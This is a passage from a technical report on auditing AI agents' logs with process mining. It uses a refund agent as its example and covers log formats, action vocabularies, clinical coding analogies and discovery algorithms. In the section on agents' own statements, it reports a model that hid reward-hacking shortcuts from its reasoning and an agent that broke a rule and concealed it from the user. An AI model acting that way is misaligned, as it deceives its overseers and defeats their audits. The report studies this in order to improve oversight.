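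Ordinary logs rarely record which call depended on which. Wu, Castelo and colleagues (2026) note in *AGENTTRAILS* that neighbouring calls may be unrelated, while a later call may use a result from many steps before. Their software links two calls if the later one's arguments contain an identifier, such as a file name, that the earlier one returned. It treats weaker similarities, such as a shared value, as candidates for a language model to refine, and keeps these distinguishable from the exact matches. For the refund agent, it could link a payment to the lookup that returned the order number. The method has had little testing so far. Wu and colleagues hand-labelled 234 dependencies in ten runs and described the results only as promising.

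### Several agents, one order

Choosing a case becomes much harder when agents share the work. Suppose the shop now uses a service agent to deal with customers and a payment agent to send money. A customer returns items from two orders, 4411 and 4412, and the payment agent refunds both in one transfer.

| Time | Activity | Agent run | Orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11:02:10 | Verify customer | Service 31 | 4411, 4412 |
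| 11:02:14 | Look up order | Service 31 | 4411 |
| 11:02:15 | Look up order | Service 31 | 4412 |
| 11:02:19 | Check policy | Service 31 | 4411 |
| 11:02:31 | Issue refund | Payment 8 | 4411, 4412 |
| 11:02:35 | Notify customer | Service 31 | 4411, 4412 |

Nobody checked the policy for order 4412. If the customer is the case, the trace is VLLPRN, and the check for the other order hides the omission. If each agent run is a case, the refund appears alone in a case without any checks, as would every other refund the payment agent made. If the order is the case, the traces are VLPRN for 4411 and VLRN for 4412, which shows the missing check. But this grouping copies the single transfer into both cases, so an auditor who adds up payments will count it twice.

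In process mining, copying one event into several cases is called convergence, and mixing unrelated events in one case is called divergence. Both distortions result from forcing each event into exactly one case, as older log formats do.

An object-centric log removes that requirement. It links each event to all the things it involved, such as an order, a customer and an agent run, which are its objects. OCEL 2.0 is a widely cited format for such logs. Calegari and colleagues give its formal definition, which rests on two relations. If E is the set of events, O the set of objects and Q a set of labels, they are

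E2O ⊆ E × Q × O and O2O ⊆ O × Q × O.

An entry in E2O links an event to an object, such as (refund at 11:02:31, "pays for", order 4412). An entry in O2O links two objects, such as (payment run 8, "delegated by", service run 31). Each event and each object has one type. An object's attributes can have timestamps, so the log can record that an order was "shipped" on Monday and "returned" on Friday.

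Most process mining tools still require ordinary cases, so the auditor may have to flatten the log for a particular analysis. They can choose the viewpoint that fits the question, then return to the full log for the next one. Calegari and colleagues converted five logs of work shared between several participants to this format, and every conversion passed their consistency checks. They wanted to predict what would happen next in a running case, not to audit it. They also note that the format makes the data more complicated and requires specialised software. For a single agent that handles one order at a time, a conventional log is enough.

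### Separate logs and missing delegations

OCEL 2.0 can store a link between two agents' runs, but someone must have recorded it. *Autonomous Multi-modal Agents for ITOps Observability* (Siddharth, Garai and colleagues, 2026), by a team at IBM, describes six agents that help engineers monitor computer systems. Each agent that records its calls writes its own log. To follow one request, an analyst has to join the logs of all the agents it reached, because the agents do not pass the telemetry trace's identifier to one another. The paper notes that passing it on would connect the logs directly.

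Joining the logs might not be enough in that system. The team lists five agents that record their calls, but the agent that generates data schemas is not among them. That agent carries out an early step in the example workflow, so a combined log would apparently omit that step.

Without a shared identifier, the shop's auditor could match the two agents' logs by order number and time, but this fails when two requests about the same order arrive close together. Recording the handover itself helps. Calegari and colleagues represent a message as two events, one for sending and one for receiving, each with the participants' names where the source has them. A sent message with no matching receipt then suggests that the message was lost or that the recipient kept no log.

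A record of which agent called which still does not show who authorised what. In the example, the service agent may have asked for a refund on both orders, or it may have asked for one and the payment agent added the other. The fault lies in a different place in each case, but the spans could look the same. Sharma and Shah (2026), in *The Agent Operating System (AOS)*, note that telemetry traces can contain every call without showing which actions took place under a particular delegation. They propose that each delegation carry an identifier, a reference to its parent, the original purpose and the limits of the authority granted, so that no agent can pass on more authority than it received. They give no experimental results for this design, but a shop could adopt the basic idea by storing the text of each handover with the order numbers it covers.

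### What the agent did and what it reports

Some records come from the infrastructure, such as the payment provider's list of transfers or the spans produced by the software around the model. Others are the agent's statements, in its written reasoning or its messages to the customer. An auditor should build events from the infrastructure's records and keep the agent's statements in a separate column. If the agent writes "I have checked our refund policy", the auditor should compare that claim with the recorded events, not count it as a policy check.

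In October 2026, Google published evidence of how far a model's statements can diverge from its actions. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives the details, and *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the relevant passage. The run was small and did not contribute to any production model. During it, signs of reward hacking (earning a high score by a trick instead of doing the task properly) became 26% more common in the model's solutions, while terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

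If the 26% rise applies to the number of shortcuts, then for every 100 at the start there were 126 at the end. The model would have mentioned about 89 of the first 100 and 80 of the later 126, so unmentioned shortcuts would have risen from about 11 to 46. An auditor who counted only the mentioned shortcuts would have seen a fall from 89 to 80 and thought the model was improving.

In a comparable run where the training process could no longer see the reasoning, the model mentioned its shortcuts about as often at the end as at the start, so the pressure on its reasoning was the likely cause. These figures describe training and are not error rates for deployed agents. Even before the pressure had taken effect, the model's reasoning didn't mention about one shortcut in nine.

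An agent's written reasoning can also reveal violations that its final message leaves out. *Is Gemini 3 Scheming in the Wild?*, a forum post, examines an agent from an official Google tutorial that received an unexpected result from a tool. In its reasoning, the model acknowledged a rule and a way to comply with it, but it then broke the rule and hid this from the user. An auditor with only the conversation would have missed the violation. Reasoning is worth keeping as a source of leads, but reasoning that mentions no violation is not evidence that the agent followed the rules.

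The infrastructure's records are more trustworthy only if the agent cannot change them. An agent that can run shell commands may be able to edit files on its own machine, including its log, so the company should store the log where the agent has no permission to write.

### Checking the log for faults

Process mining researchers have catalogued what goes wrong in event logs. Uhl and colleagues summarise a list by Bose and others of 27 faults in four categories: missing, incorrect, imprecise and irrelevant data. For agent logs, the categories suggest these checks:

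| Category | Example in an agent log | How it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Missing | One agent kept no log, or the company deleted some telemetry traces | Payments with no matching event; spans whose parent is absent |
| Incorrect | A clock was wrong, or the log recorded a failed call as successful | Operations that start before their parent; refunds that the provider never made |
| Imprecise | The log rounded times, or one general tool handled many kinds of action | Many events with the same time; one activity name that covers most of the log |
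| Irrelevant | Test runs and automatic retries remain among the real work | Runs with no real customer; bursts of identical calls |

Comparing the log with an independent record is probably the most useful of these checks. The shop's 100 runs contain 84 calls to issue a refund, with one call in each of 76 runs and two in each of the four VLPRRN runs. If every refund in the 76 runs went through, a total of 80 refunds at the payment provider would suggest that each VLPRRN run paid the customer once. A total of 84 would mean that all four paid twice, and a higher total would mean that refunds are missing from the log.

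A company may also delete data on purpose because telemetry is expensive to store, and one of the IBM team's agents recommends which traces to discard. A random sample of runs is enough to estimate how often the agent skips a check, but not to show that it never did. If the shop keeps a random 10% of its runs, a single forbidden refund will be missing from the log 90% of the time. Five forbidden refunds in separate runs will all be missing 59% of the time (0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59).

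Data in an event log can be accurate but irrelevant. Uhl and colleagues describe a patient who went from the emergency department to a surgery ward and then to cardiology. The patient had no operation and was only waiting on the surgery ward for a cardiology bed. Their algorithm identified such stays with 87% accuracy, and correcting them reduced the number of variants by 40% on average. Retries caused by an overloaded server could clutter an agent's log in the same way. Uhl and colleagues produced both a labelled version of their data and a corrected one. Keeping both would be sensible for agent logs too, because a repeated payment call that looks like clutter may be a second payment.

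### Legal duties to keep logs

Article 12 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be technically able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The recorded events must help people identify risks and substantial changes to the system, and monitor how it works in use. Articles 19 and 26 require providers and deployers to keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other EU or national law, especially on data protection, provides otherwise.

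The high-risk category includes systems for recruitment, credit scoring and emergency medical triage. A shop's refund agent would normally fall outside it, so its auditor depends on whatever records the shop chose to keep.

The Act as adopted in 2024 started these duties on 2 August 2026 for the listed uses and on 2 August 2027 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as many medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively, at the latest. An auditor relying on the duties should check which dates are in force.

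For most systems the Act does not prescribe a log format or a list of activities, so a company could keep the required records without including order numbers or delegations. The six-month minimum may also be too short for some questions. If a shop deletes its logs after six months, an auditor cannot use them to discover that an agent refunded the same order in January and again in September.

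## Clinical codes and the lack of an equivalent for agent actions

An auditor with complete, correctly ordered records can still reach a wrong answer if the activity names are wrong. Hospitals can take these names from codes that standing organisations define, publish and revise, but agents have no comparable system. How much this matters to an auditor of agents depends on how good the clinical codes are, and they are less reliable than an outsider might suppose.

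### ICD, OPCS and SNOMED CT

*Using ontologies to facilitate healthcare process mining and analysis* (Dwyer, Chammas and colleagues, 2025) describes three coding systems that a study of British patients is likely to involve. The International Classification of Diseases (ICD) covers diseases, signs and symptoms. The World Health Organization maintains it, and countries use it to compare causes of illness and death. OPCS is the National Health Service's classification of procedures. Each code starts with a letter for one of 23 chapters, mostly parts of the body, and the digits after it narrow the meaning. For example, H covers the lower digestive tract, H01 is the emergency removal of an appendix, and H01.3 is the emergency removal of an appendix that was normal. SNOMED CT, which SNOMED International maintains, is much larger, with over 350,000 medical concepts.

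In ICD and OPCS, every code has exactly one parent and no two codes overlap, so a statistician can add up a chapter without counting anything twice. A SNOMED CT concept can have several parents. It also has other kinds of links, such as from an operation to its site in the body, which software can follow to find every procedure on the colon.

H01.3 has the same definition in every hospital that uses OPCS, and a pathway researcher who finds it too detailed can use the broader code H01. Each release has a version, so researchers can state which one they used. Published mappings connect the coding systems, but most SNOMED CT concepts correspond to several OPCS codes or to a combination of them, and a human coder using the official mapping files has to choose.

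Researchers do not always take advantage of this. Helm, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Towards the Use of Standardized Terms in Clinical Case Studies*, examined 38 process mining studies of healthcare and found that only ten used ICD codes. These codes mainly name diagnoses, not steps of care. Dwyer and colleagues cite a review in which only 22% of papers mentioned how the researchers prepared their data.

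### Two codelists for the same patients

Clinical guidelines do not list the codes for the treatments they recommend. British guidance on bowel cancer, for example, recommends "surgery" without specifying which of the many OPCS codes count as surgery. A researcher therefore has to compile a codelist, the set of codes that a study counts as one kind of event. Experts usually do this by hand, in several rounds of review, and have to repeat it for data in another coding system.

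Dwyer and colleagues tested whether software could draft the list from SNOMED CT. Their query starts with a disease, looks up the part of the body where it occurs, and collects every procedure on that part. For cancers it adds chemotherapy and radiotherapy, which have no single site. The software then converts the result to OPCS codes. The first version of the query returned operations to remove the oesophagus, because surgeons sometimes rebuild it with a piece of colon. It also returned brain procedures, because older releases of SNOMED CT filed a bowel cancer that had spread to the brain under colon cancer. Stricter versions of the query removed many irrelevant codes but also some relevant ones.

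The team applied two codelists to the records of colon cancer patients at Oxford's hospitals. One came from the broadest version of the query, and the other was a benchmark of 497 codes that cancer researchers had compiled and experts had extended. With the query's list, 59.61% of the patients had no relevant event, compared with 33.12% with the benchmark. The share of patients with surgery to remove tissue was 28.23% on one list and 36.64% on the other, and the lists also differed markedly on chemotherapy, imaging and endoscopy. They agreed more closely for lung cancer, which involves fewer possible codes.

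The query's list was an automatic first draft that Dwyer and colleagues intended experts to correct, and it systematically missed tests that belong to no particular organ, so these figures do not mean that two groups of experts would disagree so widely. Still, a reader who saw only the 59.61% might conclude that the hospitals had left most of their colon cancer patients untreated, when about half of that figure came from the choice of codes. Both lists are public, so anyone can compare them to see which codes are missing from one.

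The hierarchy was of limited help when the team needed to replace detailed events with a manageable number of broader ones, a step called event abstraction. The query returned 257 codes from the chapter on the lower digestive tract, so grouping by chapter would have put nearly everything into one activity. Grouping at the next level gave 80 activities, and the SNOMED CT links for surgical method gave 48. The team instead sorted the codes by keywords in their descriptions. For example, they counted any code whose description contained "resection" or "excision" as "resection". Even with a maintained coding system, people chose the activity names to suit the question.

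### Coding errors and the move to ICD-10

Clinical coders usually assign codes after reading what doctors have written, and they make mistakes. In *Factors Affecting the Accuracy of Clinical Coding in the Casemix System*, Azzeri, Wan Musaludin and colleagues (2026) checked the main diagnosis in 445 discharge records at a Malaysian teaching hospital. A medical officer and a coding expert recoded each record without seeing the original code, and a senior expert settled any disagreement. The original code was correct in 76.4% of the records. An international review they cite found a median accuracy of 83.2%, with studies ranging from 50.5% to 97.8%.

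Coders' accuracy depended significantly on the discharge summary. They were right about 81% of the time when it stated a clear main diagnosis and about 40% of the time when it did not. Their education and years of service made no significant difference. Better training for whoever labels agent actions would probably be limited in the same way, because nobody can label an action correctly from a record that omits its result.

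Revising the codes causes a different kind of error, because the same illness can move from one category to another. The United States switched from ICD-9 to ICD-10 in October 2015. Ellis, Hsu and colleagues (2020), in *Diagnostic Category Prevalence in 3 Classification Systems*, studied the effect in the insurance claims of more than 18 million people. The number of codes rose from 14,567 to 71,486, and only 5% of the old codes had a one-to-one match among the new. Analysts normally group codes into a few hundred categories. In two widely used groupings, the prevalence of about one category in six rose or fell by at least 20% at the switch.

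Recorded heart attacks rose by 131.5% in one of these groupings and did not change meaningfully in the other. In 2015, the first grouping began to include non-STEMI, a type of heart attack, in its heart attack category, while the second had always included it. Diabetes with chronic complications rose by 92.4% in the first grouping, largely because ICD-10 has single codes for combinations that ICD-9 recorded separately. Under ICD-9, a patient with diabetes and low blood sugar got two codes, which the grouping did not necessarily connect. ICD-10 uses one code for both, and the grouping counts it as diabetes with a complication.

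Not every revision has such large effects. *Comparing chronic condition rates using ICD-9 and ICD-10* (Yoon and Chow, 2017) defined 34 chronic conditions in both versions and found similar rates for most of them before and after the switch, in a sample of a million American veterans. *Transitions between versions of the International Classification of Diseases* (Sanusi, Yan and colleagues, 2022) examined 16 conditions over 45 years in the Canadian province of Manitoba. The change from ICD-8 to ICD-9 disturbed the trends for 75% of the conditions, and the change to ICD-10 disturbed none. But only Manitoba's hospitals moved to ICD-10, while its physicians kept billing in ICD-9, which must have reduced the effect.

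Clinical codes are inaccurate in perhaps a fifth of records, and they change when their maintainers revise them. But Ellis and colleagues could trace a false doubling of heart attacks to one decision about one group of codes, because the date of the switch was known and both versions and the mappings between them were public. In the first month, 99.8% of diagnoses already used the new codes. An auditor of agents can rarely count on a known switch date, public versions and mappings, or such rapid adoption.

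### Tool names

The nearest thing to a code in an agent's log is the name of the tool it called, and developers name their tools as they please. *Understanding Software Engineering Agents* (Bouzenia and Pradel, 2025) found no common naming convention among three agents that all repair software. Many agents now get their tools from servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP). Microsoft Research's *Tool-space Interference* analysed 1,470 of these servers. tianpan.co's *MCP Server Sprawl* (2026), a blog post that links to Microsoft's work, reports 775 collisions between tool names, with 32 servers each offering a tool called "search". Similar tools can also have different names, and the post gives the example of "find_customer", "lookup_contact" and "get_account".

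When a tool can do almost anything, an auditor can learn little from its name about what the agent did. If the refund agent worked through a command line instead of separate functions, verifying the customer, reading the policy and sending the money would all appear as "run command", and the trace VLPRN would become five identical letters. To recover the activities, somebody would have to read each command and perhaps its output.

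Browsers and desktop software cause the same difficulty at the level of single clicks and keystrokes. Gubbi Mohanbabu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Computer Use Behavior Across Multiple Levels of Abstraction*, point out that clicking a Save button and pressing Ctrl+S are different inputs with the same effect. The same input can also have different effects. Shift+H types a capital letter in a text field, but it can move the user to a heading when a screen reader is on.

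Tools also change with each release. *MCPEvol-Bench* (2026) compared early and recent versions of MCP servers and found that developers had modified 32.5% of the original tools and deprecated another 22.1%. Many of these changes would not affect an audit, since a reworded description counts as a modification. *SchemaCaps* (2026) looked at a more worrying group, updates that accept every old call but widen what the agent may do, which made up 14.5% of 580 compatible changes. Two packages accounted for about three quarters of these updates, so the problem may be rare elsewhere. One package, a server for automating mobile devices, added arguments for local file paths to 37 of its tools. After such an update, a call to a tool with the same name may also involve a file on the user's machine.

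The hardest changes to notice are those where the call stays the same but its effect changes. *When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning* (2026) sent the same request to successive releases of several servers. When the request was to create a repository and gave only a name, version 1.3 of GitHub's server created a public repository and version 1.4 created a private one. An auditor counting how often an agent had published code would get the wrong number from the calls alone. The tool's description changed along with its behaviour in that case, but not in others. For example, version 0.22.2 of a database server called DBHub let a particular call alter data in a supposedly read-only mode, while version 0.22.6 rejected the call. Comparing tool descriptions will not reveal this kind of change, so the auditor needs to know which version handled each call and what that version did.

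### Attempts at an action vocabulary

Several research groups have tried to replace tool names with an action vocabulary, a fixed list of activity names with definitions. *How to Interpret Agent Behavior* (Gao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) presents the most ambitious one, Act-ONOMY, which is meant for agents of every kind. Bouzenia and Pradel devised eight categories for software repair, such as "explore", "generate fix" and "run tests". Gubbi Mohanbabu and colleagues designed MAP, which describes desktop computer use by people and agents at four levels, from single inputs to the goal of the task.

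These studies mostly report agreement as Cohen's kappa, which allows for the fact that two people will sometimes choose the same label by luck. If *p*ₒ is the share of items on which they agree and *p*ₑ is the share expected by chance, then

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ).

In one test of Act-ONOMY, two people chose the same broad action for 85.9% of the passages. They would have agreed on about 24% by chance, so kappa was 0.81, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance.

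| Vocabulary | Who or what assigns the labels | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Act-ONOMY (Gao and colleagues) | A language model, using written definitions and a library of settled hard cases | Between two people: 0.81 for the 10 actions, 0.44 for the 46 sub-actions, 0.27 for the 120 leaf categories |
| Eight repair categories (Bouzenia and Pradel) | A fixed mapping for known tools; one author for the rest, with discussion of doubtful cases | The authors checked agreement but still list subjectivity as a limitation |
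| MAP (Gubbi Mohanbabu and colleagues) | Rules for inputs and their functions; a language model for most higher-level labels | Between two people: 0.79 in a pilot. Model against manual labels: 77.3% to 87.3%, depending on the field |

Act-ONOMY comes closest to the clinical model, with numbered versions, a public repository, and a procedure for proposing new categories. Six researchers built it from 565 descriptions of agent behaviour in 20 papers. They expect the actions and sub-actions to stay fairly stable while the leaf categories, the most detailed level, continue to grow. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that relying on papers is a weakness, because papers tend to describe what agents are designed to do and leave out small steps that appear only in logs.

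The agreement figures are a more serious obstacle for an auditor. People agree well on the ten actions, but these are too broad for the refund log. Verifying the customer, looking up the order and checking the policy would probably all count as "retrieval". VLPRN would then differ from VLRN only in having three retrievals instead of two, and an auditor couldn't tell which one was missing. The leaf categories separate more kinds of step, but the two people chose the same leaf label for only 30% of the passages.

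Language models agreed with one another much better. Their agreement on leaf categories, measured by a version of kappa for several labellers, was 0.65 on the 523 passages that all three tested models had marked. This agreement does not show that the models were right, because they may interpret text in similar ways. When Gao and colleagues compared each model with a person on 36 passages, the leaf labels matched in only 31% to 36% of cases. The 523 passages also exclude every case where one model marked an action and another did not.

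Bouzenia and Pradel's categories are easier to apply because they cover one kind of work. The researchers applied them to 120 runs containing 2,822 calls to language models, but 8.3% of the actions fitted no category, and they excluded these from the later analysis. Some were attempted actions by one agent, AutoCodeRover, that its own software could not interpret, and such errors were common in its failed runs. Leaving them out makes the failed runs look more orderly than they were. An auditor would do better to label such actions "other" and examine them.

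In MAP's main dataset, 99.2% of the fields with a fixed vocabulary received a defined label instead of "unknown". The vocabulary therefore covers nearly everything people and agents did on a desktop, but a defined label can still be wrong. The model's choice of method, such as "open" or "edit", matched the manual label for 79.5% of actions on average, and for only 63.4% in a set of long agent traces. In 93.4% of the errors that Gubbi Mohanbabu and colleagues inspected, the model had placed the boundary between two steps differently from the person labelling by hand. For example, opening the Save As window to change a file's format could be the end of one step or the start of the next.

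The choice of level also affects the result of a comparison. The team scored, out of 100, how similar the recurring patterns in two sets of traces were. At the level of clicks and keypresses, an agent scored 42.8 against sighted people, who scored 86.2 against one another. At the level of methods, the agent scored 73.5 and the people 76.8. Depending on the level, the same recordings support the conclusion that the agent works very differently from people or much as they do, so an audit report needs to state the level it used.

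Other vocabularies serve narrower purposes. *SLR-Eval* (2026), a test of how well agents design software specifications, used a language model to sort every tool call in 522 runs into six activities. One of these, reading the assigned proposal, would not apply to an agent working in a shop. *AgentHabit* (2026) defines 23 aspects of behaviour, such as when an agent asks for clarification. These help compare agents' working styles but do not name the steps of a process.

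*Canonical Procedural Actions* (2026) is closer to what the shop needs. It includes a versioned codebook for retail and defines an action by its observable goal, its output, the change it makes and the conditions it requires. Under a definition like this, sending a customer's money back is a refund whether the agent calls "create_refund", runs a shell command or fills in a web form. The protocol also allows one message to contain several actions, such as explaining a decision and asking for bank details.

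None of these vocabularies has the standing of ICD, and better definitions alone may not change that. In Malaysia's payment system, as Azzeri and colleagues explain, the main diagnosis influences how much a hospital receives more than anything else does, so the hospital employs coders and has reason to check their work. No company's payment yet depends on how it codes its agents' actions. Until that changes, auditors will mostly have to maintain their own vocabularies.

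### When an update moves the policy check

Suppose the shop worries about the ten VLRN runs, in which the agent issued a refund with no recorded policy check. Its developers change the refund tool so that "create_refund" checks the policy itself and rejects any order that doesn't qualify. The agent then stops calling the policy tool because it no longer needs to.

There are 100 similar requests the next month. All 80 runs with a refund lack a P in the new log, compared with 10 of 80 (12.5%) in the old one. An ordinary approved refund is now logged as VLRN, just like the runs that prompted the change, so the auditor's report shows skipped checks rising from 12.5% to 100% at the point when skipping became impossible. This happens because one record now covers what used to take two, much as with diabetes and low blood sugar in ICD-10.

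A mapping can also miscode refused requests. For example, the agent calls "create_refund", the tool rejects the call, and the agent declines the request and tells the customer. If the mapping turns every call to that tool into an R, the trace reads VLRDN, as though the agent had paid the refund and then declined the request.

A mapping for the new version can fix both errors. A successful call becomes two events, P and then R, and a refused call becomes P alone. The auditor should add P only if the tool's response contains the result of the check. Otherwise, if a fault or an override that a developer left in the code let payments through unchecked, the log would show policy checks that never took place.

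The old runs must keep the old mapping, because the new one would wrongly add a P to the ten suspicious runs. Dates don't reliably separate old runs from new ones, since a company may release an update to some of its servers first or withdraw it after a day. *When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning* demonstrates that ordinary routing can then send a call to a different version of the tool from the one the agent prepared it for. The log therefore needs to record the tool's version for every call.

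### Small error rates in long traces

Even a low rate of labelling error leaves many long traces with at least one wrong label. If each label is wrong with probability *e*, independently of the others, the chance that a trace of *n* steps has no wrong label is (1 − *e*)ⁿ. With an error rate of 2%, about 90% of five-step traces are entirely correct, compared with about 36% of 50-step traces and less than 2% of 200-step traces. To get 90% of 50-step traces entirely correct, the auditor would need an error rate of about 0.2%.

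The effect of labelling errors depends on what the auditor wants to know. The refund log contains 494 events, so a 2% error rate would produce about ten wrong labels, most of them in different runs. A count of variants would then include several that never occurred, and the auditor would waste time on them because compliance problems tend to be among the rare variants. The errors would matter less for finding runs that skipped the policy check, which depends mainly on the label P. Of the 80 runs with a refund, 70 include a check, and only one or two of these would lose the P label by mistake, so the ten VLRN runs, which have no check, would still stand out.

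Real errors are rarely independent. In MAP, a misplaced boundary can mislabel several neighbouring actions, so more traces are free of errors than the formula predicts, but the rest contain more errors each. A wrong rule for one tool mislabels every call to it. Such errors are more dangerous than scattered ones because they form a pattern that auditors can mistake for a finding. In the extreme case of the moved policy check, every label in the new log could correctly reflect the tool's name and the conclusion would still be wrong in all 80 runs.

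### Maintaining a vocabulary

An auditor can borrow much of the clinical practice on a small scale, starting with written definitions. Each entry should state what evidence counts as the activity and what resembles it but does not count. For the refund agent, the first version might look like this:

| Label | Activity | What counts | What does not count |
|---|---|---|---|
| V | Verify customer | The identity service confirms a match | The customer gives a name |
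| L | Look up order | The order system returns the order | A search with no result |
| P | Check policy | A tool returns the refund rules or a decision on this order | The agent writes that it has checked |
| R | Issue refund | The payment function accepts the payment or fails to answer | A payment that the software blocks or refuses |
| D | Decline refund | The shop's system records a refusal | A refusal that the agent only considers in its reasoning |
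| N | Notify customer | The mail service accepts a message stating the decision | A draft |
| X | Other | Any other action | Nothing; the auditor reviews these regularly |

The entry for R includes payments that time out, because the money may have gone.

The table and the mapping from tools to its labels need separate version numbers because they can change separately. The shop's update, for example, changed the mapping but not the definition of a refund. Every event in the log should keep its raw record and the versions of the tool and the mapping, so that others can repeat or dispute the labelling.

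Two people should then label a sample of the same events without seeing each other's labels or the software's. A third can settle disagreements, as in the Malaysian study. The sample needs to be large, because even if the software labels all of 150 randomly chosen events correctly, its true error rate could still be as high as 2%, at 95% confidence. Rare labels need extra cases, because a random sample of 150 of the refund log's 494 events would include only about six of its 20 declined requests.

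Agreement between the two people shows whether the definitions are clear. Comparing the software's labels with the settled ones shows whether the software applies the definitions correctly. The auditor should calculate both figures, overall and for each label, since a high overall score can hide a poor one for P. Low agreement often results from faults in the definitions. In an early trial of Act-ONOMY, two of its authors labelled sentences from papers and reached a kappa of only 0.53 for the broad actions. After an hour and a half of discussion and some clearer rules, they reached 0.87 on new sentences. Agreement can be lower on real trajectories, as the later tests of the finer categories showed, so the sample should come from the log under audit.

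The mapping needs rechecking whenever a tool changes. Release notes and tool descriptions reveal some changes but miss unannounced ones. It is more reliable to keep a small set of test calls with known effects, such as a refund request for an order that doesn't qualify, and run them against a test copy of each new version. If an effect has changed, the auditor revises the mapping, labels a fresh sample, and applies the new mapping to the calls that the new version handled. If the vocabulary's definitions have changed, the old logs also need relabelling so that comparisons between the two periods use the same vocabulary. Labelling one month of runs under both versions of the vocabulary shows how much of any difference comes from the labels.

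Sometimes the old detail cannot be recovered. If the new refund tool checks the policy but returns no record of the result, no mapping can show whether a particular check took place. The auditor can still compare the two periods using a broader activity, "handle refund decision", that covers both the check and the payment. The American insurance data suggest that broad categories are steadier. When Ellis and colleagues grouped diagnoses into the 19 chapters of the World Health Organization's scheme, no chapter jumped by as much as 20% at the switch to ICD-10. But the broader activity would not reveal a skipped policy check, so the auditor would have to ask the developers to make the tool record each check.

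## Reconstructing the workflow that agents follow

Once the events have reliable names and a reliable order, an auditor can work out what the agent usually does. For the refund log, the table of five variants is almost enough to show this. Most real logs have many more variants. *Automata from Agent Traces* reports 1,521 different sequences in a public collection of 1,824 customer service runs for a simulated shop. That is too many for a person to take in, so auditors use process discovery to condense the traces into a model.

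### The directly-follows graph

The simplest such model is the directly-follows graph, a diagram with an arrow from one activity to another wherever the second came immediately after the first. Each arrow is labeled with the number of times this happened. *Visual Drift Detection for Sequence Data Analysis of Business Processes* (2020) describes it as the first overview that process mining tools produce, and several discovery algorithms start from it.

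To build one, the auditor puts a start marker and an end marker around each trace, as in the formal definition in *Revisiting the Alpha Algorithm To Enable Real-Life Process Discovery Applications* (2023), and counts every adjacent pair. VLPRN contains the pairs start–V, V–L, L–P, P–R, R–N and N–end. Sixty runs followed that variant, so each of those pairs gets 60. Adding the other four variants gives these totals:

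| From | to V | to L | to P | to R | to D | to N | to end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 94 | 6 | | | | | |
| V (verify customer) | | 94 | 6 | | | | |
| L (look up order) | 6 | | 84 | 10 | | | |
| P (check policy) | | | | 70 | 20 | | |
| R (issue refund) | | | | 4 | | 80 | |
| D (decline refund) | | | | | | 20 | |
| N (notify customer) | | | | | | | 100 |

The arrow from L to R represents the ten runs with no recorded policy check, and the arrow from R to itself represents the four runs with two refund calls.

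Graphs of industrial logs are far larger than this one, so analysts often delete the infrequent activities and arrows, as *An Entropic Relevance Measure for Stochastic Conformance Checking in Process Mining* (2020) explains. If the auditor removes every arrow with a count below 10, four arrows disappear, including the one from R to R. The diagram then shows each refund followed by a notification, and a reader couldn't tell that the agent ever called the payment function twice. The arrow for the skipped policy check has a count of 10, so it stays, but a cut-off of 11 would remove it too.

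Such filters make diagrams legible, but how often something happens has little to do with how much harm it does. An auditor who filters should keep a list of the deleted arrows and the runs they came from. When the AgentTrails software of Wu and colleagues merges several runs into one graph, it similarly records which runs each link came from, so the user can fade out the rare links or search for them.

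A less obvious weakness is that arrows from different runs can join into a path that no run took, because each arrow covers only two neighbouring events. The six LVPRN runs supply an arrow from the start to L, and ordinary runs supply the arrows from L to P, P to R and R to N. Together, these arrows form the path LPRN, in which the agent refunds a customer it never verified, even though all 100 runs included verification. Before reporting a path from such a graph, an auditor has to find a run that followed it.

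### Alpha, heuristics and inductive miners

A directly-follows graph also can't show whether two arrows leaving an activity mean "do one of these" or "do both, in any order". Discovery algorithms, usually called miners, try to tell the two apart.

The alpha algorithm, the first of these methods, checks which orders occurred for each pair of activities. If *a* sometimes came directly before *b* but never directly after it, the algorithm infers that *a* leads to *b*. If both orders occurred, it treats the two as parallel, and if neither did, as unconnected. In the refund log, the policy check (P) leads to both refunding (R) and declining (D). R and D never occur next to each other, so the algorithm infers a choice between them. V and L occur in both orders, so it treats them as parallel.

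The algorithm ignores frequency, so the six runs that looked up the order first count as much as the 94 that did not, and a single mislabelled event could have the same effect. It also cannot represent a step that immediately repeats. Because R follows R in four runs, the algorithm treats R as parallel to itself and leaves it out of every connection. The finished model therefore allows a refund at any moment, even before the agent has identified the customer.

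The heuristics miner takes frequency into account. It scores each possible arrow by how consistently the two activities occur in that order. If |*a* > *b*| is the number of times *b* directly follows *a*, the score is

(|*a* > *b*| − |*b* > *a*|) / (|*a* > *b*| + |*b* > *a*| + 1),

and for a step that repeats it is |*a* > *a*| / (|*a* > *a*| + 1). The arrow from L to P scores 84/85, or 0.99. The arrow from L to R scores 0.91, V to L scores 0.87, and R to R scores 0.80. With a threshold of 0.9, the miner keeps the skipped check and drops the double refund. It also rejects the arrow from V to L, despite its 94 occurrences, because the six reversed runs count against it, although many versions then restore an activity's best arrow to keep the model connected.

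The result is a dependency graph. Unlike a directly-follows graph, it has no arrows between steps that the miner classifies as concurrent, as *Improving Heuristic-based Process Discovery Methods by Detecting Optimal Dependency Graphs* (2022) notes. The graph still doesn't distinguish choices from parallel steps. According to *Business Process Mining* (2016), a further stage turns it into a causal net, which lists the combinations of steps that may come before and after each activity.

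The inductive miner looks for a way to divide the activities into groups so that all the arrows between groups run forward. For the refund log, the groups are {V, L}, {P}, {R, D} and {N}. V and L stay together because arrows run both ways between them, and R and D stay together because neither leads to the other. The miner then cuts every trace into the matching pieces and repeats the procedure within each group. The first group contains VL 94 times and LV six times, so the two steps may come in either order. In the second group, P is missing from ten runs, so the miner makes it optional. The third group contains R, D and RR, which becomes a choice between declining once and refunding one or more times. In the fourth group, N appears in every run.

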